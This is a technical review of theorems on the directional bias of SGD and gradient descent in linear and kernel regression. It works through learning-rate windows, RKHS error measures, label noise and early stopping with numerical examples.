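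It remains to show that this direction is close to the top eigenvector. The proof uses the Gershgorin circle theorem, by which every eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. For the matrix of inner products between the inputs, these sums are at most nι, so γ₁ is at most d₁ + nι. The curvature along the first part's direction is almost d₁, so its Rayleigh quotient is at least 1 − ε times the maximum.

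### How nearly perpendicular the inputs must be

The informal theorem requires only that the dimension be polynomial in the number of examples. The formal version requires 3nι < d_n and d₂ + 4nι < d₁, plus the condition that links the overlaps to ε. A lemma gives ι = 2√(log(2n²/δ)/p), where δ is the probability that some pair of inputs overlaps by more than ι.

The paper's own simulation, which has 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, is far from meeting these conditions. For δ = 0.05, ι is about 0.072 and 3nι is about 21.5, while the smallest squared length is about 0.25. The first condition would require roughly 70 million dimensions. The second would require more than 80 billion, because the two largest squared lengths typically differ by only 0.01. With lengths drawn this way, the typical gap shrinks like 1/n, so the required dimension grows roughly as n⁴.

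Yet Wu and colleagues report that the Rayleigh quotient reached its maximum in that simulation. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The proof allows for the possibility that all the overlaps in a row have the same sign and add up, whereas random overlaps are positive about as often as negative and mostly cancel. The effect evidently extends beyond the range the proof covers, but the theorem does not determine how far.

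### Kernels with an empty window

Both theorems require d₁ to be larger than d₂. If all the examples have the same squared length, they all become unstable at the same learning rate, so no learning rate leaves one oscillating while the others settle. The random lengths in the linear-regression model create a gap between d₁ and d₂, but many common kernels have no such gap.

For the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/s²), and the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), every diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is 1. The first-stage window should then run from 2/(1 − C₁√n·τ) to 2/(1 + C₂√n·τ), where C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. The lower end is above the upper end, so the window is empty.

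In an appendix, Luo and colleagues list both kernels as examples that satisfy their assumption of diagonal dominance. They also list the bilinear, polynomial and hyperbolic tangent kernels, which depend on the inner product of the inputs. But the appendix assumes that all inputs have length 1, so these three kernels have a constant diagonal as well. Every kernel on the list can therefore have a diagonally dominant Gram matrix, but the theorem allows no first-stage learning rate for any of them. This follows from comparing the window with the list. Luo and colleagues do not mention it, although a lemma in their proof does state the gap between d₁² and d₂² as a condition.

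The theorem would also be of little use for a kernel with a constant diagonal. If every diagonal entry is 1 and nτ is 0.01, all the eigenvalues lie between 0.99 and 1.01 by the Gershgorin theorem. The training loss is then almost equally steep in every direction, so it hardly matters which eigenvector the residual follows.

A wider Gaussian kernel gives larger differences in curvature but violates the assumption of diagonal dominance. For example, if two of three points are close together, with a kernel value of 0.9, and the third is far from both, the rows of K are (1, 0.9, 0), (0.9, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with squared lengths 1.81, 1.81 and 1. At rates between about 1.1 and 2, SGD overshoots on the two neighbours and converges on the isolated point, so some directional bias is possible. But the neighbours' rows are almost parallel, and the flattest eigenvector is the difference between their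 two weights. Every step on either neighbour adds error along that eigenvector, so the two-part argument does not cover this case.

Inner-product kernels keep their window if the inputs have different lengths, and a polynomial kernel widens it. With k(x, x′) = (x·x′)², a 1% gap between squared lengths becomes 2% between diagonal entries and 4% between the squares of those entries. Luo and colleagues simulate almost this kernel on inputs of varying length. However, their first-stage rate of 0.1 is far below the window, which cannot start lower than about 1.9.

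### Results without near-orthogonality

Near-orthogonality is unnecessary when the learning rate is small. In *Randomized Kaczmarz converges along small singular vectors*, Steinerberger (2020) proved a version of the result for randomized Kaczmarz, which solves a linear system Ax = b one equation at a time. Each step picks an equation with probability proportional to the squared length of its row in A, then moves the current estimate the shortest distance that satisfies that equation. This is SGD with a separate learning rate for each example, chosen so that the error on that example becomes zero.

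For any full-rank matrix A and a system with an exact solution, the average component of the residual along singular vector i after k steps is

(1 − σ_i²/‖A‖_F²)^k × its starting value

where σ_i is the singular value and ‖A‖_F² is the sum of all the squared singular values. The smallest singular value gives the slowest decay. Steinerberger also tried the method on a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with one singular value near 0.0001 and the rest between about 0.5 and 1.5. After 10,000 steps, the cosine between the residual and the smallest singular vector was about 0.9.

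*Where Have All the Kaczmarz Iterates Gone?* (2025) extends this analysis to systems with noise in both A and b. *Complex Stochastic Gradient Descent and Directional Bias in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* extends the analysis to SGD for kernel regression with complex numbers. It does not require the Gram-matrix assumptions of Luo and colleagues, which it describes as "(slightly) restrictive".

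These formulas are unsuitable for moderate rates because they describe the average residual, in which positive and negative errors cancel. In the two-point example at a rate of 0.275, a step multiplies the steep error by −1.2 on one example and by 1 on the other. If SGD picks one of the two at random, the average factor is −0.1, the same as for GD. The average steep error therefore shrinks tenfold at every step, while the average size of the error grows by 10%. For a fixed learning rate and independent draws, the average residual of SGD follows the path of GD, so the bias that Wu and colleagues proved does not appear in it.

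*Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) studies SGD with decaying step sizes and gradient noise that persists at the solution. In a ten-dimensional simulation, the mean squared error along the three directions with the strongest noise was 1.76, 1.33 and 1.35 times as large as when noise of the same total variance was spread evenly over all directions. This error comes from noise that SGD has not yet averaged out. In the theorems above, by contrast, the labels have no noise, and the error comes from examples that SGD has not yet fitted.

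*High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) analyses fixed, large learning rates without treating the steps as infinitesimal. It shows that when SGD draws a fresh Gaussian input at every step, quantities such as the test loss and the average curvature follow a deterministic path as the dimension grows. The networks make linear predictions, but each coefficient is a quadratic function of the trained parameters, so the curvature changes during training. The results do not extend the directional-bias theorems, because in this limit all inputs have nearly the same length and no small group of long examples becomes unstable before the rest.

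## From the direction of the error to generalisation bounds

A simple identity connects the direction of the residual to its size. For a least-squares loss with Hessian H, a residual r that contributes training loss L satisfies L = ½rᵀHr, and its Rayleigh quotient is rᵀHr / rᵀr. Dividing one by the other gives

squared distance from the solution = 2L / Rayleigh quotient

At a fixed training loss, a higher quotient therefore means the parameters are closer to the solution. The quotient cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue h₁, so the squared distance is at least 2L/h₁, and it equals this minimum only when the residual lies along the top eigenvector. The squared distance is largest, at 2L/h_n, when the residual lies along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, h_n. Luo and colleagues prove the lower bound for any least-squares problem with an exact solution, regardless of the inputs or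 the algorithm that produced the parameters.

To relate distance from the solution to test error, both Wu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues make assumptions about the labels and about how to measure the error.

### The part of the error a schedule can change

SGD and GD move only within the span of the training inputs, so they cannot learn the part of the true parameters w* outside that span under any schedule. Wu and colleagues call the resulting test loss the approximation error. The rest of the test loss is the estimation error, which depends on where in the span training stops. Their inputs point in random directions, so the test loss is equally steep in every direction. The estimation error is then μ‖r‖², where r is the residual within the span and μ is the mean squared length of an input divided by the dimension p.

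In this model, the estimation error is a very small part of the total test loss. In the simulation, the 100 training inputs span only 100 of the 10,000 dimensions. If training starts from zero and w* has no special relation to the inputs, even a perfect fit removes only about 1% of the initial test loss on average. The choice between annealed SGD and GD can change the final test loss by no more than that. The proofs need p to be far larger than n, and the larger p is relative to n, the smaller the share of the total test loss that the schedule affects. The bounds below compare only estimation errors and leave out the approximation error.

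Kernel regression allows the same split. Let f̂ be the function with weights K⁻¹y, which fits every label, and let b be the difference between the current weights and these. Suppose that a true function f* in the RKHS generated the labels without noise. Then f* − f̂ is zero at every training input and is therefore orthogonal to all the kernel functions k(x_i, ·). The current function f differs from f̂ by a sum of those kernel functions with weights b, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

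‖f − f*‖² = bᵀKb + ‖f̂ − f*‖²

The last term is the approximation error and bᵀKb is the estimation error. If c_i is the component of b along eigenvector i of K, then

training loss = (1/2n) Σ γ_i² c_i²

estimation error = Σ γ_i c_i²

A residual along eigenvector i with training loss L therefore has an estimation error of 2nL/γ_i.

For example, with ten training points, a training loss L of 0.001 and eigenvalues from 0.01 to 1, the quantity 2nL is 0.02. The estimation error is then 0.02 if the residual lies along the top eigenvector and 2 if it lies along the flattest. In both cases, the root-mean-square error on the training labels is about 0.045. With a smooth kernel, a residual along a flat direction typically has opposite signs at neighbouring inputs, and a function that changes that fast between neighbours has a large RKHS norm.

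GD reaches the higher figure only if the target is large enough. At the learning rates in Luo and colleagues' theorem, GD shrinks every component of b at every step, so if it starts from zero, its estimation error cannot exceed the squared RKHS norm of f̂. For a target with a squared norm of 1, GD would stop at a training loss of 0.001 with an estimation error below 1, and part of its residual would have to lie along steeper directions.

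### The two theorems

| | Wu and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Linear regression | Kernel regression |
| Measure of error | Test loss, inputs in random directions | Squared RKHS norm |
| Smallest estimation error at training loss L | μnL/γ₁ | 2nL/γ₁ |
| SGD, moderate rate then annealed | At most (1 + ε) times the smallest | Mean square root at most (1 + 4ε) times the square root of the smallest |
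| GD | At least (1 − ε)γ₁/γ_n times the smallest | At least (1 − ε)γ₁/γ_n times the smallest |
| SGD, small rate | Same as GD | No bound |

The proofs are short given the results on direction. In the kernel case, bᵀKb is at most γ₁‖b‖², and annealed SGD makes ‖Kb‖ almost γ₁‖b‖ on average. Replacing ‖b‖ by ‖Kb‖/γ₁ gives nearly the minimum. For GD, bᵀKb is at least γ_n‖b‖² and ‖Kb‖ is almost γ_n‖b‖, so the same substitution with γ_n gives nearly the maximum. In the example with ten points, the theorem implies that GD reaches about a hundred times the best possible value once it has run long enough.

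The SGD bound for kernels is weaker than it looks because it limits the average of the square root of the error. A few bad runs can make the average error large while leaving this average low. The training loss in the bound also comes from an average, that of ‖Kb‖, and individual runs may stop at other losses. Luo and colleagues conclude that SGD beats GD "with high probability". Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its mean, limits the probability of failure to at most (1 + 4ε)/√(γ₁/γ_n). With ε = 0.05, this limit is 12% for an eigenvalue ratio of 100 but 60% for a ratio of 4, which is too high to guarantee that SGD wins with high probability.

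In Wu and colleagues' linear simulation, squared lengths run from about 0.25 to 1, a ratio of about 4. Their theorem bounds the error of each run directly and doesn't have this problem, but in that simulation it could guarantee at most a fourfold difference in an estimation error that makes up about 1% of the initial test loss.

### Equal training loss or equal computation

Both theorems compare algorithms at the same training loss. In practice, the amount of computation is usually fixed instead, and this can change which algorithm ranks higher.

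The two-point example from Wu and colleagues is easy to check. Their annealed SGD took 33 passes through the data to reach a training loss of 0.00096 and ended 0.022 from the solution. GD at a constant rate of 0.275 gets below that loss in nine passes. After 33 passes, it is about 0.000015 from the solution, roughly 1,500 times closer than SGD.

Most of that gap comes from the low second-stage rate, 0.025. At 0.125, SGD would remove the steep error in one pass. Ten passes at 0.275 and one at 0.125 leave SGD about 0.00015 from the solution, while GD after 11 passes is still 0.017 away. The theorems cover both second-stage rates (0.125 is the upper limit of the range) but do not distinguish between them, because they concern only the direction of the final residual.

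An algorithm can make up for a worse error direction by lowering its training loss further. The estimation error at training loss L lies between 2nL/γ₁ and 2nL/γ_n, so if an algorithm lowers its loss by a further factor of γ₁/γ_n, its estimation error is no larger than the smallest on the original level set, whatever the direction of its residual. In the ten-point example, GD would have to lower its training loss from 0.001 to 0.00001. At the highest learning rate in Luo and colleagues' theorem, GD removes about 0.01% of the error along the flattest eigenvector per step, so this hundredfold reduction takes about 23,000 more steps.

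### The choice of test metric

The factor of γ₁/γ_n depends on measuring the kernel error in the RKHS norm. The table shows the same two residuals from the ten-point example, measured in three ways.

| Measure | Residual along top eigenvector | Residual along flattest eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between weights, bᵀb | 0.02 | 200 |
| Squared RKHS norm, bᵀKb | 0.02 | 2 |
| Mean squared prediction error at the training inputs, bᵀK²b/n | 0.002 | 0.002 |

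The advantage is 10,000-fold in the first row, 100-fold in the second and absent in the third. The measure in the third row is twice the training loss, so it is the same everywhere on a level set. Regression usually aims for a low mean squared error on new inputs. If the new inputs weight the errors in the same way as the training inputs did, that error is also the same everywhere on the level set.

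In general, how much the direction of the error matters depends on the mismatch between the training and test losses. Nakkiran's ratios of test to training curvature measure this mismatch when the two losses share eigenvectors. Suppose the training curvatures are 10.5 and 0.09 and the test curvatures are 10 and 0.1. The ratios are 0.95 and 1.11, so at equal training loss, a residual along the top direction has a test loss about 15% lower than one along the flat direction. With the same badly conditioned training loss but an isotropic test loss, which has equal curvature in all directions, the difference would be 117-fold.

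If the test inputs instead come from a population in which the top direction is twice as important, with a curvature of 20, its ratio rises to 1.90. The test loss after annealing is then about 1.7 times the test loss after stopping with the error along the flat direction.

Random sampling tends to produce a mismatch that favours annealing. For a fixed set of parameters and noiseless labels, the average of the training loss over all possible training sets is the test loss. The maximum of an average cannot exceed the average of the maxima, so the largest training curvature is on average at least as large as the largest test curvature. The training loss is therefore on average at least as steep as the test loss along its own top eigenvector. If the training set is large enough to determine every parameter, the same reasoning shows that the training loss is on average no steeper than the test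 loss along its flattest eigenvector. The mismatch can reverse only if the sample is unlucky or the test data come from a different population. Both the mismatch and the benefit of annealing shrink as the training set grows relative to the number of parameters.

The RKHS norm is better justified for classification. In an RKHS, the error at any input x is at most ‖f − f*‖ times √k(x, x). Suppose k(x, x) = 1 and the true function is at least 0.5 above or below zero at every input, with its sign giving the class. Any f within 0.5 of f* in RKHS norm then classifies every input correctly. The estimation errors of 0.02 and 2 correspond to distances of 0.14 and 1.41. If the approximation error is negligible, the classifier at distance 0.14 is guaranteed to classify every input correctly, while the one at 1.41 might still do well but has no guarantee.

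Beugnot and colleagues use a sharper version of this argument. They cite a result that if two classes are separated by a margin and the class probabilities vary regularly enough, the excess classification error is at most exp(−c/‖f − f*‖) for some constant c. Squared prediction error gives only a polynomial guarantee. They conclude that training on squared error can be mismatched to classification even when the training and test data come from the same distribution, because the RKHS norm is the better guide to classification error. The argument depends on the classes being nearly noiseless.

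### Noisy labels

When the labels are noisy, training no longer converges to the true function, and getting close to the solution it does converge to may be undesirable. Interpolation, which means fitting every training label exactly, also fits the noise. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, it adds σ²/γ_i on average to the squared RKHS error along eigenvector i, so it adds the most error in flat directions, where γ_i is small.

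The true function is usually weaker there as well. If its squared RKHS norm is 1, the squared component of its values at the training inputs along eigenvector i is at most γ_i. The table below shows the squared RKHS error from fitting each of two directions completely or not at all, starting from zero, with a noise variance of 0.01.

| Direction | Squared signal | Error if unfitted | Error if fitted |
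|---|---|---|---|
| Steep (γ = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Flat (γ = 0.01) | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |

The best choice is to fit the steep direction and not the flat one. Idealised GD at a small rate does this if it stops at the right time, with a total error of 0.11. Annealed SGD fits the flat direction first, including its noise. When it reaches the same training loss, its total error is about 1.02, nine times as high. GD also has a lower squared prediction error against the true function at the training inputs, but only by a factor of nearly three.

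Reducing the noise variance to 0.0001 reverses the result. At the training loss where GD has fitted only the steep direction, GD's error is 0.10 and annealed SGD's is 0.011. In this example, the result depends on whether the signal in the flat direction is stronger than the noise.

Wu and colleagues remark in a footnote that their results extend easily to noise that is independent of the inputs. This is true of the results on direction, because with more parameters than examples SGD and GD still converge to a solution that fits every label. The comparison of test errors extends only if the noise is also small enough. In their linear model, fitting noise of variance σ² moves the parameters by an average squared distance of σ²/γ_i along eigenvector i, so fitting the flattest direction improves the test loss only if the squared component of w* in that direction is larger than σ²/γ_n.

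Beugnot and colleagues state such a limit for their version of the result, which uses plain GD. After scaling both losses to have a largest curvature of 1, they require the test error of the exact training solution to be at most a quarter of the training loss at which training stops. In the example above, this ratio is about 90 at the higher noise level and about 9 at the lower one. Annealing still helps at the lower level, so the condition is stricter than necessary there. They expect the condition to hold often in practice, because with large amounts of data poor optimisation limits generalisation more than missing information does.

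### When early stopping is unnecessary

The classical argument for early stopping favours the opposite directional bias from the theorems on annealed SGD. As Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) summarise it in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, training first learns the structure that examples share and only later fits labels that cannot be predicted from the inputs, so the test error is lowest before interpolation. In kernel gradient flow (GD in function space with infinitesimal steps), stopping early leaves the flat directions mostly unfitted, which protects against noise.

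Boncoraglio and Zdeborová show that this protection is sometimes unnecessary. In their model, the inputs are random points on a sphere in p dimensions. Most labels are +1 or −1 according to a linear rule, and a fraction ρ are random. The number of examples grows in proportion to p, and the kernel is a smooth function of the inner product of two inputs. In the limit of high dimension, its Gram matrix behaves like

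K ≈ A·XXᵀ/p + B·I

where the rows of X are the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. (A constant term drops out of the errors.) The first part learns the rule. The second adds only to the similarity of each training input with itself, so the function can reach a random label through a narrow spike at that input, with almost no effect on new inputs.

The spikes act as built-in regularisation. They keep every eigenvalue of K at or above about B, which limits how much the noise can grow in flat directions. After training to interpolation, the kernel's predictions on new inputs are the same as those of ridge regression on the linear part alone, with a penalty set by B/A. (Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared norm to the training loss.) Early stopping lowers the classification error on new inputs exactly when

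B/A < π/(2(1 − ρ)²) − 1

The threshold is about 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random, 1.45 at 20% and 5.3 at 50%. It does not depend on the number of examples per dimension or on the size of the random initial weights.

Below the threshold, the test error reaches a minimum and then rises. Above it, the error falls until interpolation, but the final function is over-regularised. Once a kernel exactly at the threshold has fitted every label, including the random ones, it has a lower test error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time. Kernels below the threshold can match this error with a suitable explicit ridge penalty, while early stopping only comes close.

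Training too long can raise test error only slightly. For a kernel with B/A of about 1.89, early stopping helps once more than 26% of the labels are random, and the plotted contours of its benefit range from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of test error.

These results weaken the case for leaving flat directions unfitted, but they don't compare SGD with GD. Gradient flow always fits steep directions first, so the phase diagram shows only whether it should go on to fit the flat ones. Luo and colleagues' theorem can't provide a comparison between SGD and GD here, because all the inputs have the same length, which makes the theorem's first-stage window empty.

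Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images from CIFAR-10, of which 1,400 were cars with random labels. In smaller or shallower networks and in models with fixed features, the test error on cats and dogs eventually rose as training fitted the random labels. Larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their lowest test error after fitting every car's random label, and hardly deteriorated afterwards. The pattern persisted with other losses, data augmentation and a learning rate that warmed up and then decayed. The curves resemble those of the kernel at the threshold, but the kernel analysis does not explain how training would give a network similar properties.

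## Whether the effect needs stochastic noise

The directional bias can arise without randomness. The two-point example and the proof by Wu and colleagues both work for any order of the training examples. Beugnot and colleagues showed that GD can also produce the bias, at a constant learning rate.

### Gradient descent at one constant rate

On a quadratic loss, GD multiplies the residual along each eigenvector by 1 − ηh at every step, where h is the Hessian eigenvalue. Plotted against h, the size of this factor is a V with its lowest point at h = 1/η. The slowest direction is therefore always at one end of the spectrum, either the flattest or the steepest. The two ends decay equally fast when

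ηh₁ − 1 = 1 − ηh_n, which gives η = 2/(h₁ + h_n)

GD decays slowest along the flattest direction when the learning rate is below 2/(h₁ + h_n), and along the steepest direction when it is above. GD diverges above 2/h₁, so the useful learning rates, where the steepest direction decays slowest, lie between 2/(h₁ + h_n) and 2/h₁. They make up h_n/(h₁ + h_n) of the stable range, or roughly one divided by the condition number.

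With h₁ = 1 and h_n = 0.01, the window for η runs from 1.980 to 2. At η = 1.99, each step multiplies the error by −0.99 in the steep direction and by 0.9801 in the flat one. The ratio of steep to flat error grows by only about 1% per step, so it takes about 230 steps to grow tenfold. The table compares this rate with two lower ones. Each run starts with an error of 1 in each direction and stops once the training loss is 0.005 or less.

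| Learning rate | Steps to reach the loss | Squared distance from the solution at that loss | Squared distance after 230 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.0098 |
| 1.980 (the boundary) | 116 | 0.019 | 0.0002 |
| 1.99 | 230 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

At equal training loss, the run at 1.99 has about a hundredth of the squared distance of the run at 1. But it took 230 steps to reach that loss instead of one, and after 230 steps the run at 1 is just as close. For a long run of fixed length, the boundary rate is the best of the three. It also gets most of the benefit at equal training loss, because it keeps the two errors equal, so the error along the flat direction doesn't dominate.

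With more than two directions, the top eigenvector also has to separate from the second. If h₂ were 0.999, opening a tenfold gap between the two would take about 1,140 steps at the same rate. Beugnot and colleagues acknowledge that the number of steps may be very large, and they do not recommend such rates for kernel regression. They aim to explain why large rates help in deep learning. They add that annealing would avoid the narrow window, because GD could take some steps at or just above 2/h₁, where only the top direction fails to shrink, and then continue at a lower rate.

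### The bound on test loss

Their main theorem compares two runs of GD from the same starting point, one below the boundary and one in the window above it. Both stop once the training loss is within α of its minimum. Let κ_T be the condition number of the training loss and κ_U that of the test loss, which is also quadratic. Then

test loss at the large rate ≤ 34 × (κ_U/κ_T) × test loss at the small rate

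Nakkiran's lemma assumed that the two losses have the same eigenvectors. This theorem allows the eigenvectors to differ, but it assumes the least favourable alignment between them.

A simplified version has a factor of 2 in place of 34. Suppose the two losses have the same minimum, and each run stops with a training loss between α/2 and α. Let the large-rate residual lie exactly along the steepest training direction, with length x, and the small-rate residual along the flattest, with length y. If the test curvatures range from u_n to u₁, then

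- h₁x²/2 ≤ α, so the test loss at the large rate is at most u₁x²/2 ≤ αu₁/h₁.
- h_n y²/2 ≥ α/2, so the test loss at the small rate is at least u_n y²/2 ≥ αu_n/(2h_n).

Dividing the first bound by the second gives 2(u₁/u_n)(h_n/h₁), which is 2κ_U/κ_T. The paper's proof sketch reaches the same result but misprints u_n/h_n as h_n/u_n. The factor of 2 appears only because the runs may stop at different losses, and it disappears if both stop at exactly α. In the full proof, small errors along the other eigenvectors raise the constant to 17, and the paper allows another factor of two for losses with different minima.

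The bound guarantees that the large rate does better only when κ_T is greater than 34κ_U. It therefore guarantees no advantage in the linear simulation in *Direction Matters*, where the condition number is about 4. With κ_T = 100 and κ_U = 1, it guarantees that the large rate has at most 34% of the small rate's test loss, while the actual figure in the table is 1%.

Beugnot and colleagues warn that a badly conditioned training loss doesn't improve the large-rate result. The smallest training curvature, h_n, appears only in the lower bound for the small rate, so reducing it raises κ_T and makes the small-rate result worse.

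The theorem also limits α from below and above. The lower limit comes from its noise condition, which requires the exact training solution to have a test loss of at most α/4. (A second lower limit matters only when κ_T is below 18κ_U, where the theorem's bound is vacuous anyway.) The upper limit ensures that GD takes enough steps to align the residual before it stops, but its formula is extremely conservative. For the runs at 1 and 1.99 in the table, it gives a value below 10⁻²⁹⁰, although about 0.005 would be enough for the alignment argument. Taken literally, the two limits together would require a training solution with practically no test error.

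Beugnot and colleagues say they cannot conclude from the theorem that the large rate is better for ordinary regression with training and test data from the same distribution, because κ_T/κ_U can approach 1 as the sample grows. Classical theory treats early-stopped GD as a spectral filter, which fits directions with large eigenvalues and leaves the rest mostly unfitted. GD in the large-rate window does not act as such a filter because it fits the top direction last. Beugnot and colleagues see more potential for a benefit when the test data come from a different distribution, when data augmentation adds directions to the training set that the test set lacks, and in classification.

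### Why a margin favours the RKHS norm

The bound is strongest when κ_U = 1, which holds for the squared RKHS distance in function space. That distance suits classification with a margin because it limits the error at every input. Beugnot and colleagues prove a version of this that allows some label noise.

Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the average label at every input is at least δ away from zero. With δ = 0.8, for example, each label is correct with a probability of at least 90%. Suppose also that the RKHS contains a function f* that has the correct sign everywhere and is at least δ/2 away from zero. If C is an upper bound on √k(x, x), then any f closer to f* than δ/(2C) in RKHS norm also has the correct sign everywhere, so no classifier can make fewer errors. A fixed bound on the mean squared prediction error does not guarantee this, because the average can be small while f has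 the wrong sign on a small share of the inputs.

With κ_U = 1, the theorem's factor becomes 34/κ_T, but this factor applies to distance from f*, not to accuracy. Two functions within δ/(2C) of f* classify equally well, even if one is much closer to it than the other. Label noise can also move the exact fit far from f*, in which case the lower bound on α excludes low training losses.

### How large the rate has to be

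In the kernel setting of Beugnot and colleagues, the learning rate GD needs can be much smaller than one proportional to the number of examples, so Wu and colleagues' objection that GD would need such a large rate does not always apply.

The difference comes from how much the examples overlap. For n examples of length 1 and the usual loss with the factor ½, the Hessian eigenvalues add up to 1, so h₁ lies between 1/n and 1, and the stability threshold 2/h₁ lies between 2 and 2n. For 1,000 perpendicular examples, the threshold is 2,000. If instead the examples have on average half their squared length along one common direction, h₁ is at least 0.5 and the threshold is at most 4, however many examples there are. The threshold for SGD on a single example is 2 in both cases.

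The objection therefore holds for the nearly perpendicular data in the SGD theorems but not for data with a few dominant directions, where the bound on GD is also most likely to be informative. With a Gaussian kernel, for example, widening the bandwidth brings the top eigenvalue of K/n closer to 1 and the threshold closer to 2, while the smallest eigenvalue falls and κ_T rises. No first-stage learning rate meets the conditions of the SGD theorem for kernels with this kernel.

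In such cases, GD needs a precisely tuned learning rate. If κ_T is 10,000, the rate has to lie within the top 0.01% of the stable range unless annealing follows. In neural networks, training may do some of this tuning, because full-batch GD tends to bring the largest curvature to about 2/η. Beugnot and colleagues note that this resembles their learning-rate window but do not claim that their theorem explains it.

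### What noise does in least squares

GD can produce the bias, but noise might still have a benefit of its own. For least squares on a fixed training set, the average position of SGD with independent draws matches GD's position at every step under the same schedule. When the test loss is convex, the average loss over many positions is at least the loss at their average. Noise therefore cannot bring SGD's average test loss below GD's after the same number of steps.

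Paquette, Paquette and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, use this argument for continuous-time models of SGD and then calculate the loss exactly. They study SGD with a batch size of 1 and repeated passes over the data, in the limit where the numbers of examples and parameters both become large. The test loss then follows a deterministic curve:

test loss of SGD = test loss of gradient flow + accumulated effect of the noise

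The losses on the two sides are compared at the same sum of learning rates. The noise added at each moment is proportional to the squared learning rate and to the current training loss, and later training gradually removes it. For a convex test loss, the noise term is never negative, even if the test data come from a different distribution. Paquette and colleagues conclude that noise gives no implicit regularisation in this setting. The harm is often small, though, and it eventually disappears if the model can fit the data perfectly or if the learning rate falls to zero slowly enough for training to converge.

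This does not contradict the SGD theorems. Wu and colleagues compare SGD and GD at the same training loss, which SGD may take longer to reach, while Paquette and colleagues compare them at the same point in training.

The data also differ, because all examples in the high-dimensional model have nearly the same length, which rules out a first-stage window. The noise adds error along each eigenvector in proportion to the curvature, and training removes error in the same proportion, so the noise doesn't concentrate error in steep directions either. If the training loss held steady at L, the mean squared error would settle at about ηL in every direction.

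SGD can be much faster than GD. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, h₁, limits GD's learning rate, while the average squared length of the examples limits SGD's. SGD also takes n steps per epoch, one for each example. If the examples have length 1, an epoch of SGD reduces the error along the flattest direction about nh₁ times as fast as a step of GD. This factor is the top eigenvalue of the data matrix and ranges from 1 for perpendicular examples to n for parallel ones.

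Paquette and colleagues call this effect implicit conditioning. They compare SGD with a stronger baseline, GD with momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next. The number of epochs momentum GD needs grows with the square root of the condition number κ, which is the largest eigenvalue of the data matrix divided by the smallest. The number SGD needs grows with the average condition number κ̄, which uses the average eigenvalue (the trace divided by n) instead of the largest. The implicit-conditioning ratio κ̄/√κ estimates how many epochs SGD needs for each epoch of momentum GD. If the data matrix has a top eigenvalue of 500, an average of 1 and a minimum of 0.05, then κ is 10,000, κ̄ is 20 and the ratio is 0.2, so SGD needs about a fifth as many epochs.

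The ratio was below 1 for most of the image datasets they examined. They also trained a two-layer network on 500 CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes, once with each of two activation functions. The ratio stayed above 1 with one activation function, and momentum GD was faster in the long run. It stayed below 1 with the other, and SGD was faster. When training is limited, an experiment can therefore find a lower test loss for SGD simply because SGD has progressed further in training.

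### Using each example once

The argument about averages changes when SGD never reuses an example. Its average path then follows GD on the population loss, not the training loss, and SGD can in principle beat GD run on the training set. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares one pass of SGD at a decaying rate with GD stopped at the best time, and shows that neither is always better.

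GD is at most a constant factor worse than SGD when the eigenvalues of the population Hessian fall quickly and without large gaps, as in a power law with exponent above 1. For some of these problems, GD is better by a power of n. In the example where SGD does better, the labels depend on one direction with curvature n^(−0.9), and at least n² − 1 other directions have tiny curvatures that add up to about 1. Each training input then has a large component that is almost perpendicular to those of the other inputs. GD uses these components to fit part of every label, which doesn't help on new inputs. Even without label noise, GD's excess test loss falls no faster than n^(−0.2), while SGD's falls at least as fast as log(n)/n.

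SGD gains that advantage only when the sample size n reaches about 10³⁰. With a million noiseless examples, a direct calculation for this model gives an excess test loss of about 0.04 for GD trained to a perfect fit and about 0.75 for SGD, both starting from 1. SGD's loss stays high because one pass at the specified rates covers only about 13% of the distance along the direction that matters. The comparison leaves out the large-rate effect, because Wu, Bartlett and colleagues keep GD's learning rate at or below half its stability threshold.

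### Models with more than one solution

In linear regression, noise can change the path training takes but not the solution it reaches. In a neural network, it can change both, and the evidence for a benefit is stronger there.

Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, prove that GD and SGD with large steps can converge to different solutions in diagonal linear networks, whose coefficients are products of trained parameters. When the true solution is sparse (most of its coefficients are zero), large steps consistently help SGD recover it but can prevent GD from doing so. Both effects are strongest just below the learning rate at which training diverges. Beugnot and colleagues find that rates close to this threshold help GD in kernel methods, so whether a large rate helps or harms GD can depend on the model.

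*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) reports similar experiments on diagonal networks, in which the learning rate started large and was lowered after 10%, 30% or 50% of the iterations. The final test loss depended on when the rate was lowered. Noise was not enough without large steps. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues simulated diagonal networks and found that some large learning rates made the loss rise sharply while the average curvature fell, which cannot happen in linear regression.

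Lan, Schäfer and Liu (2025), in *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested whether the noise has to come from the data. They built two-dimensional training losses by drawing 30 functions with replacement from a set of 30 and averaging them. This can create a false minimum that is deep and wide in the training loss but has a high loss on the full set. Over 100 starting points, SGD had an average test loss of about 5.3, while GD and GD with added Gaussian noise both averaged 11 or more. SGD tended to avoid places where gradients varied a lot between examples, a sign that the minimum depends on the particular sample. The effect is on which minimum SGD reaches, and it does not depend on the direction from which SGD approaches any of them.

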